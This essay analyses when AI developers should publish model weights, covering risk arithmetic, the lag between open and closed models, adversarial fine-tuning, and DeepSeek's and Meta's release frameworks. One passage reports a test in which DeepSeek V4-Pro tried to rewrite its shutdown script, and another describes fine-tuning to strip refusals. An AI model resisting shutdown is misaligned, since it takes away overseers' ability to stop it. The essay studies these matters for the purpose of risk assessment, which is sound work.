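If a model's marginal risk is low but the total risk has passed the limit, the response should come mostly from governments and defenders, who can screen DNA orders or fix software faster. A single developer cannot bring the total back down, but it can at least avoid presenting a low marginal figure as proof that the situation is safe. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, in which the AI developer Thinking Machines explains the release of its model Inkling, calls a finding that a model adds no new danger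 "important but not sufficient".

A closed model with good filters gives attackers less help than an open model with the same test scores, so the correct baseline for assessing an open model is the help an attacker can actually get from the closed one. Kapoor and colleagues add that an assessor should test those filters rather than assume they work.

### The value of waiting

Even a release with an acceptable expected risk may be premature if the developer could soon learn more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed irreversible decisions such as building on wilderness. They showed that if waiting will bring new information, acting now has an extra disadvantage, because it gives up the chance to use that information.

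Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, on top of what hosted access provides. There is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it would cause a harm of 30. The developer has three options:

- **Release now:** 2 − 0.05 × 30 = 0.5
- **Never release:** 0
- **Wait one period, learn the truth, and release only if the model is safe:** 0.95 × 1 = 0.95

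A developer that considered only the first two options would release the model now. Waiting is almost twice as good, because it gives up one period's benefit to avoid all of the harm. In this example, releasing now is better than never releasing if the chance of danger is below 6.7% (2 in 30), but it is better than waiting only if that chance is below about 3.4% (1 in 29). Between these two figures, a developer that didn't consider waiting would release a model it should have held back for now.

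All of this gain comes from learning. If the developer learned nothing during the first period, a release in the second would be worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the developer would never release and would end up with 0. If its tests never raised a false alarm but missed some dangerous models, waiting would still be better as long as they caught at least 69% of them. A developer should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn during a delay, and how.

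### If someone else would release anyway

The result changes if a rival may publish an equally dangerous model. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival does so at the end of the first period, and that once one such model is public, another adds neither benefit nor harm. If the rival releases, the public gets one period's benefit and the full expected harm, for a total of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.225.

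| Decision | No rival | 50% chance of a rival release |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait one period | 0.95 | 0.225 |
| Never release | 0 | −0.25 |

Releasing now is the best choice in the second column. If the rival's chance of releasing is q, waiting is worth 0.95 − 1.45q, so waiting and releasing now are worth the same when q is about 0.31. A developer that cites rivals to justify a release therefore has to argue that one of them will probably publish an equally dangerous model soon, not just that one might.

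This probability rises with the length of the delay. If such releases happen at random, once every six months on average, the chance of at least one is about 15% within a month and 39% within three months. Short delays are therefore easier to defend than long ones, provided the developer can learn something useful in that time.

The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer. Most importantly, it treats the rival's decision as fixed. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count the expected risk from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it assumes the others will. A reply to *marginal risk is bs* gives an extreme example. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligent system, and the first to succeed has only a 10% chance of making it safe. The risk of catastrophe is then about 89%, and it would still be about 86% if one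 developer withdrew. Each can therefore truthfully say that stopping alone would make little difference, even though the risk would be zero if all three stopped.

The calculation also assumes that a second dangerous model does no extra harm. This is roughly true if any attacker could download the first one. It is less true of accidents, which *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicts will increase with the number of users. A second model may also be cheaper to run or easier to adapt.

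The calculation also omits the preparation society can do during a delay. This favours waiting, because a model held back today may do less damage later. If one period of preparation halved the harm from 30 to 15, the rival's release would be worth 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 instead of −0.5. Waiting would then be worth 0.6, more than releasing now, even with the 50% chance of a rival.

The figures of 5% and 30 are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain, so the example is more useful for showing which estimates a developer needs than for reaching a verdict.

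### How far open models trail closed ones

To estimate what rivals will publish, a developer should start with how far open models trail closed ones. The newest estimate, from 3 December, is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's overall score. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, made a similar estimate from METR's time horizons.

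AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how far open-weight models trail the frontier at hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* does the same using an Epoch AI index. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
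|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall score, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 3 months |
| Raschka | Overall score, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Time horizon | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking tests, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
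| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The lag is shortest on general, public tests, which developers can tune their models to. An assessor worried about one dangerous capability should use a lag measured on that capability. For hacking, the lag is probably about half a year. AISI found that it had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months in 2025, but Barry's later figure shows no further narrowing. None of these estimates covers biology.

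Leading companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so open models may trail the best existing models by more than the table suggests.

The gap in scores between open and closed models can also suggest a different lag from the one measured in months. Epoch AI found that open models were on average four months and 8 index points behind. But the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points takes almost seven months. The four-month figure measures how long ago closed models passed open models' current level, so it may not predict when open models will reach closed models' current level, especially after a sudden improvement. AISI likewise doubts that the past lag in hacking ability can predict when open models will match the jump that came with Claude Mythos Preview.

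A forecaster can estimate when an open model will reach a threshold by adding the lag to the forecast for closed models. If the trend line reaches a dangerous score of 180 in September 2027, as in the earlier example, an open model would reach that score between January and April 2028.

### How falling costs widen access

A published model may still be too expensive for most attackers to use. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so for now the added risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

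This protection does not last. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the same rate applied to the Firefox exploits, one that cost $1,000 in October 2026 would cost about $77 a year later and $6 a year after that. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year.

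Part of the fall in cost comes from new models that do the same work with less computation, so the cost of running any one set of weights falls more slowly. This makes little difference to an attacker if the newer models are also open. In a risk model, lower costs mainly raise the number of attackers and attempts. In the earlier ransom example, those increases added more to the losses than the change in success rate did. An assessor should therefore estimate who could afford to misuse the model one and two years after release, as well as on the first day.

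### Using the lag to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argues that attempts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading will eventually fail, because these capabilities become cheaper and easier to reproduce, so society should use the buffer to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) describes three responses society can prepare: avoiding a harmful use (for example, by making it illegal), defending against it, and limiting and repairing the damage afterwards.

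AISI similarly describes the lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* uses this argument to explain why it does not favour an immediate ban. It argues that if closed systems are under control when a dangerous open model is close, they should have about six months to warn people and help them prepare.

The argument is strongest for cyberattacks, because defenders can use a better model to find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar one. Project Glasswing was an attempt to do this, but some maintainers could not keep up, and hospitals or power companies may take years to replace old equipment. Six months is even less likely to be enough for biology, where preparation may require new laws, factories for protective equipment or better ventilation in public buildings.

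Society also gets the full benefit of the lag only if the closed developer recognises the capability at once and tells the people who can act on it. If testing the model and warning them takes three months, half of a six-month lag is gone. Theft of the weights could remove the lag altogether, and distillation (training a model on another model's answers) could shorten it. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts at distillation in October 2026 and introduced new protections.

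Assessing a threshold before any model reaches it can give defenders more time to prepare. If a defence takes 18 months to build and open models trail closed ones by six months, defenders need to start a year before a closed model crosses the threshold to finish by the time the first open model does. A forecast can persuade them to start that early. Closed developers therefore have a reason to publish their forecasts, since the people who most need them often work outside those companies.

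### From monitoring to exemption in US policy

The US government has mostly chosen to monitor open models without restricting them. In July 2024, NTIA (2024), an agency of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting the weights of currently available systems. *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considered three options: restricting open weights, monitoring them and being ready to respond, or accepting and promoting openness. NTIA chose monitoring, recommending that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and act on the results, while keeping the option of restricting some kinds of model later. NTIA thought the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions were necessary or that they never would be.

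This was reasonable advice about the models of 2024, most of which were far from any serious threshold. But later restrictions can apply only to models released after them. If monitoring shows that a published model is dangerous, a government can warn people and strengthen defences, but it can't take the model back. To preserve NTIA's option of restricting models later, monitoring therefore has to detect a capability in closed models or in models that developers have not yet published.

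US policy in 2026 does this only in part. In June President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed companies a framework for these reviews. It leaves out open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that companies voluntarily submit closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, but that the government may later review open models that make a breakthrough.

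Stan (2026) reports in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that later that month the White House also left open-weight AI off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security. Mozilla says Washington debated banning open models and decided against it. By mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist either, although Zhou describes narrower measures such as bans on government purchases.

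The exemption makes some sense while open models trail closed ones that the government has already tested, because those tests give warning of what open models will soon be able to do. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has also examined the open model GLM-5.2 after its release, and found that it was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

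However, the lag is an average across models, and an open model may be the first to reach a dangerous capability in some field. The government would then have exempted the one kind of release it cannot reverse. A review before publication would be most valuable in that case, even if it took only a few weeks.

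## How to decide whether to publish a model's weights

Since nobody can recall published weights, a developer has to assess the most dangerous version that anyone could make from them, as well as the model it plans to publish. The assessment has five steps:

1. Test the model without the filters and monitoring that protect a hosted service.
2. Estimate how dangerous an adversary could make it with further training, better tools and more time.
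3. Compare it with models that people can already use.
4. Measure how far the worst version is from the level believed dangerous.
5. Choose a form of release, which may stop short of publication.

### Test the model that people will download

When someone downloads a model's weights, the hosted service's filters stay on the developer's computers, so tests run with those filters are weak evidence about an open release. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy on open releases on 3 December 2026. It calls for testing every open-weight candidate without these filters, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

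The provider's filters can make a large difference to test results. DeepSeek had commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate a version of its V4-Pro model, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. In one test, the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A developer that tested only the filtered version would have seen less than a third of these attempts.

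The shutdown test measured what the model tends to do, while most threshold tests measure what a model can do. DeepSeek's policy distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that is also inclined to. This distinction is less useful for open weights, because an attacker can train a harmless model to behave badly. Good tendencies still protect ordinary users from accidents. The developer should therefore judge the risk of misuse by the model's abilities, and the risk of accidents by both its abilities and its tendencies.

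The tests also need to cover the ways people will use the model. Thinking Machines tested its open model Inkling with text, images and audio in 17 languages. It paired harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar, which shows whether a model can tell them apart. Other tests checked whether the model could recite dangerous knowledge and apply it in realistic settings.

### Estimate the worst an adversary could make of it

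In adversarial fine-tuning, evaluators train a model further to find the worst that someone could make it do once its weights are released. This training can remove the model's refusals, which reveals the knowledge it already contains, or teach it new dangerous skills, and a real attacker could do both.

OpenAI tried to teach its open-weight model gpt-oss new skills in biology and cybersecurity before publishing it in August 2025. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls the method "malicious fine-tuning". For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating threats, gave the model a web browser, and trained it on the tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in an environment where it could write and run code. They then compared the altered models with other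 open and closed models.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its High level in both fields. Compared with other open models, it may have added a little biological capability but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

This is good evidence that gpt-oss was less capable than o3, but it does not show how far gpt-oss was below the High threshold. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had rated ChatGPT agent High in biology as a precaution, although the agent reportedly performed much like o3 on the company's tests. If o3 was close to the threshold, a slightly weaker model could soon cross it with better tools.

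Thinking Machines used a milder form of adversarial fine-tuning on Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small. It trained both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested their knowledge and skills in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The fine-tuned models gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models.

Four outside organisations also tested the models before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested weapons and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. None found a capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open models.

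Removing refusals is a weaker test than training for dangerous skills, so the Inkling results are less informative about a determined attacker than the gpt-oss results. The weaker test was easier to justify because Inkling was not among the most capable models. A developer testing a model near the frontier should also try to train it for dangerous skills. Thinking Machines' account of the assessment contains no scores, so readers cannot check how close the results were.

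An evaluator should describe the adversary that the test imitates, including their expertise, training data, tools, time and computing budget. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, but for a model that cost $300 million to train, that could still be up to $3 million. Few lone attackers could pay this, but a state could, and if whoever altered the weights shares them, anyone can use them.

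A developer cannot test a model with methods that do not exist yet, however large its budget, so it has to add an allowance for them. The previous section's example assumed that others' improvements triple a published model's effective compute each year, and that scores rise by 20 points for each tenfold increase. Together, these assumptions imply a rise of about 9.5 points a year. A model that scored 60 before adversarial fine-tuning and 66 afterwards would then reach about 85 in two years. A developer that relied on the score of 60 would underestimate the model's later score by about 25 points.

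### Remove dangerous knowledge before release

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. For an open release, this works better than a filter on requests, because the protection is in the weights.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with existing defences added after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

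However, the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. They were also far smaller than the best open models. Thinking Machines considers filtering promising for biology, where much of the knowledge consists of specific findings that a model learns from particular documents. But it warns that a more capable model might work out the missing information by general reasoning.

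Filtering seems less effective against hacking, which depends more on general programming skill. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro and published the weights in November 2026. The Next Web reported in October that filtering cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filter removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model.

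The value of that reduction depends on how hard the remaining tasks are. If scores on this test follow the S-shaped curve described earlier, and each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 2 to α + βS, then a fall from 90.5% to 81% is equivalent to dividing effective compute by about 2.5. Others' improvements would cancel the benefit in about ten months if they tripled effective compute each year.

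An attacker might undo the effect of Moonshot's data filtering sooner by training the model on the kind of material that Moonshot removed. A developer that filters its data should therefore repeat the adversarial fine-tuning and report the resulting score as well. More companies will soon face this question, because Alibaba and Tencent have also announced measures to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

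### How DeepSeek compares a model with others

Under DeepSeek's policy, the first stage in deciding whether to publish a model's weights is to compare the model with others. The 12-page document covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares the candidate with a set of open-weight models and a set of frontier models. ChinaTechNews describes the frontier set as leading closed models available through an API.

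The comparison places the candidate in one of three tiers. The fullest account of their conditions comes from 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

| Tier | Position in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open reference model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the frontier set | A red-line analysis, strict mitigation, tests without hosted safeguards, and approval from the company's ethics committee |
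| L3 | At or above the frontier set | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

A red line is a limit on risk that DeepSeek will not cross. At tier L2, DeepSeek must prioritize measures that still work after release, such as changes to the model itself, and consider releasing the model in stages. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable in any tier, it will not go ahead with the release. It could pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

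According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each risk. This avoids the weakness of overall rankings described earlier. But because the weights are a single package, the developer has to satisfy the conditions for all four risks before publishing any weights.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from teams such as management, safety, law and product development. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the company may also invite outside experts when necessary. The policy separates the staff who evaluate models from those who manage releases, which should help, but the company still makes the final decision.

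It is unclear whether the policy is still in force. On 4 December, a day after publication, 观察者网 found that the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website, although users had saved copies. Its design is still worth examining because other developers of open models face the same choices.

### An invented model in DeepSeek's tiers

Suppose a developer has a candidate for open release and a test for each of the four risks. A score of 80 marks the dangerous level on every test. The candidate's scores come from its most dangerous version after adversarial fine-tuning, and the evaluators have fine-tuned the open reference models in the same way. The last column assumes that others' improvements add 9.5 points a year.

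| Risk | Best open model | Best frontier model | Candidate | Tier | Time until the candidate becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 74 | 66 | L2 | 18 months |
| Chemical and biological | 75 | 78 | 72 | L1 | 10 months |
| Harmful manipulation | 35 | 40 | 42 | L3 | 4 years |
| Loss of control | 50 | 60 | 48 | L1 | 3.4 years |

The tiers rank the candidate against other models, which in this example has little to do with how close it is to causing severe harm. Its tier is lowest on chemical and biological weapons, where it is closest to danger, and highest on manipulation, where it is furthest from danger.

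If people can already download a model that scores 75 on biological tests, releasing another that scores 72 probably adds little risk, which is a reason to be lenient about L1. But the new model could still make a harmful capability easier to use. Thinking Machines checked Inkling for this by considering how it handles images and audio, how much it can be customised and how accessible it is.

The existing open model is only about six months from the dangerous level. A developer that relied only on the L1 label might publish its candidate without disclosing this. DeepSeek's risk estimates include a model's cumulative as well as marginal contribution to risk, which could reveal the problem. A simpler solution is to do a red-line analysis for every risk, whatever its tier.

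A model can also change tier while its abilities stay the same. Suppose a later candidate scores 76 on cyberattacks, above the best frontier model's 74. It falls in L3, so the developer has to document a safety margin. A month later, another company launches a closed model that scores 79. The candidate drops to L2, where the developer still has to do a red-line analysis but is no longer explicitly required to document a margin.

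The danger has not fallen, because the candidate is still only 4 points from the dangerous level, or about five months of improvements. Attackers cannot download the new closed model, so publishing the candidate would add nearly as much risk as before. New closed models mostly don't lower the marginal risk of a release, though new open models can. A developer should therefore keep any requirement that applied when it first tested the candidate, unless its estimate of the danger itself has changed.

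The choice of reference models also affects a candidate's level. Leaving out the strongest frontier model could move a candidate from L2 to L3, and leaving out the strongest open model could move it from L1 to L2. Both mistakes make the rules stricter. Including an open model whose score is too high is more worrying, because candidates would then look weaker by comparison.

Chance can have the same effect. If each test in the example had 100 independent tasks, a candidate with a true score of 66 would score lower than an open model with a true score of 62 about a quarter of the time. The candidate would then be placed in L1 instead of L2 and avoid the committee's review. Developers can reduce this problem by using larger tests or by applying the stricter tier when two scores are close.

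### Check the distance to the danger level

A red-line analysis can correct for the weaknesses of a comparison because it starts from the harm. DeepSeek bases its analysis on version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It covers five kinds of red line across the four risks, and describes each danger by the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that enables it.

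An analyst might draw a red line at a model that anyone can download and that can guide novices through making a known pathogen. A model with the same capability might not cross that line if only vetted laboratories could use it. Publishing the weights makes the model available to anyone, so the developer can avoid crossing the line only by limiting the capability or by showing that other obstacles would stop attackers.

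The margin then has to be large enough to cover whatever may change after publication. In the invented example, a developer that wanted two years of protection would need a margin of about 19 points. The candidate model would pass on manipulation (38 points) and loss of control (32), but fail on cyberattacks (14) and chemical and biological weapons (8).

According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full margin analyses. Judgement is unavoidable, but without those analyses outsiders cannot tell whether a "sufficient" margin covers two years of improvements or two months, or check later whether the company underestimated them.

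DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with each release, summarising the test results and giving the reasons for the decision. DeepSeek could also include its safety margin in the card. A sentence such as "we expect the weights to stay below our biological red line for at least two years, assuming threefold yearly improvement" would not help attackers make a weapon. Other researchers could dispute the assumption, and everyone could see whether it held.

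Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, set out a different approach in its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025. It started with catastrophic outcomes and the threat scenarios that could produce them, then assigned each model to one of three levels:

- **Critical:** the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a threat scenario, and Meta could not sufficiently reduce the risk. Meta would stop development.
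- **High:** the model would give significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling it fully. Meta would not release the model.
- **Moderate:** the model would not give significant uplift towards any scenario. Meta could release it with suitable safeguards.

These levels are tied to harm, so a rival's new closed model would not by itself change a model's level. Under Meta's rules, a developer would probably focus on the candidate's biological abilities, which DeepSeek's tiers place in L1. But "significant uplift" is as vague as the wordings discussed earlier, and "uniquely" again requires comparison with other models. If two models could each enable the same attack, a developer could argue that neither does so uniquely.

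DeepSeek's tiers are easier to apply, since anyone with the same tests can work out which of two models scores higher. It is more important to know whether a model has reached one of Meta's fixed danger levels, but that is harder to determine. A developer could compare a model's scores with those of other models to decide how much testing it needs, and use a fixed danger level to decide whether to publish its weights.

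### Choose a form of release

A developer unsure about publishing the weights has several other options. Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, and at each stage choosing the most open option that the evidence supports.

| Form of release | What outsiders can do | What control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for defenders | Find and fix weaknesses | Chooses the users and can withdraw the model |
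| Monitored public access | Send requests | Filters requests, watches for misuse and closes accounts |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train the model on their own data without receiving the weights | Monitors the training and use, and can revoke access |
| Internal access for vetted researchers | Study and alter the model's inner workings | Chooses the researchers and sets the conditions |
| Published weights | Run, alter and share the model | Can only issue warnings and new versions |

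Hosted fine-tuning offers many of the benefits of an open model, because a hospital or a software company can adapt the model to its own work. It also lets attackers do more than ordinary hosted access does. The developer should test what attackers could do with hosted fine-tuning before offering it, and adversarial fine-tuning already provides most of the necessary evidence.

Defenders may also need access that lets them fine-tune a model. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. OpenAI made a set of safety filters by fine-tuning gpt-oss. A staged release that offered defenders only a chat window would rule out such work.

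Each stage needs a question that can be answered at that stage. Thinking Machines says its stages should not lead automatically to publication, but it has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what should stop the process. Without such conditions, a model could advance on schedule just because nothing obviously went wrong.

An absence of misuse on a hosted service is fairly weak evidence that publishing the model's weights would be safe. Suppose a developer monitors 100,000 users and finds no serious abuse. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, at the 95% confidence level. If 10 million people later downloaded the weights, that rate would mean about 300 serious abusers. The real number could be higher, because careful attackers avoid monitored services and wait for a version they can run in private.

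A developer can also release different versions of a model in different ways. In the invented example, a smaller version might score 55 on chemical and biological tests and would not become dangerous for more than two and a half years. The developer could publish that version immediately and offer the larger one only as a hosted service.

Whether to publish the full candidate depends mostly on its cyberattack abilities, because an open model with stronger biological abilities already exists. The candidate scores 66 on cyberattacks and the best open model scores 62. Improvements by others would close that gap in about five months, so publishing the candidate now would give attackers its abilities about that much sooner.

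Those five months are valuable if defenders can use them. The developer could give security teams access first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, and delay publication until the teams had fixed the most serious flaws the model found. If the teams had no capacity to fix more flaws, the delay would achieve much less, and the developer would have a stronger case for publishing, provided the margin on cyberattacks was acceptable.

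### Plan for what happens after release

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can still learn how people use and alter the model, and warn others. DeepSeek plans to follow public reports and research about its released models, and to accept reports of problems at a published contact address. This is useful, but it depends on someone else discovering the danger and making it public, and attackers who improve a model have no reason to announce it.

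The developer should therefore keep testing the published weights itself, perhaps every six months, with the best tools and training methods available at the time. If the candidate's cyberattack score rose from 66 to 75 in the first six months, rather than to the expected 71, it would be on course to reach the dangerous level within another four months instead of the twelve originally forecast.

That warning helps only if the developer has already decided who should receive it and what they could do. Security teams could fix the flaws that the model is good at exploiting, companies that make DNA to order could tighten their checks, and sites that host models could remove versions trained for attacks. Some of these measures take longer than four months, so the developer should share its forecast on the day of release instead of waiting for a bad result.

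Licence terms are a weak substitute for such a plan. DeepSeek says its licence and acceptable-use terms cover the harms in its policy, but ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which places almost no restrictions on use. Stricter terms would give the company grounds to sue a careless business, but they would not deter someone already planning a serious crime.

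The results should also inform the decision about the next model. If a published model approaches a red line faster than its developer predicted, the developer should assume faster improvement when it sets the margin for the successor. It may have to keep the successor's weights private even if that model is only slightly more capable, because the time its predecessor was supposed to provide is already gone.
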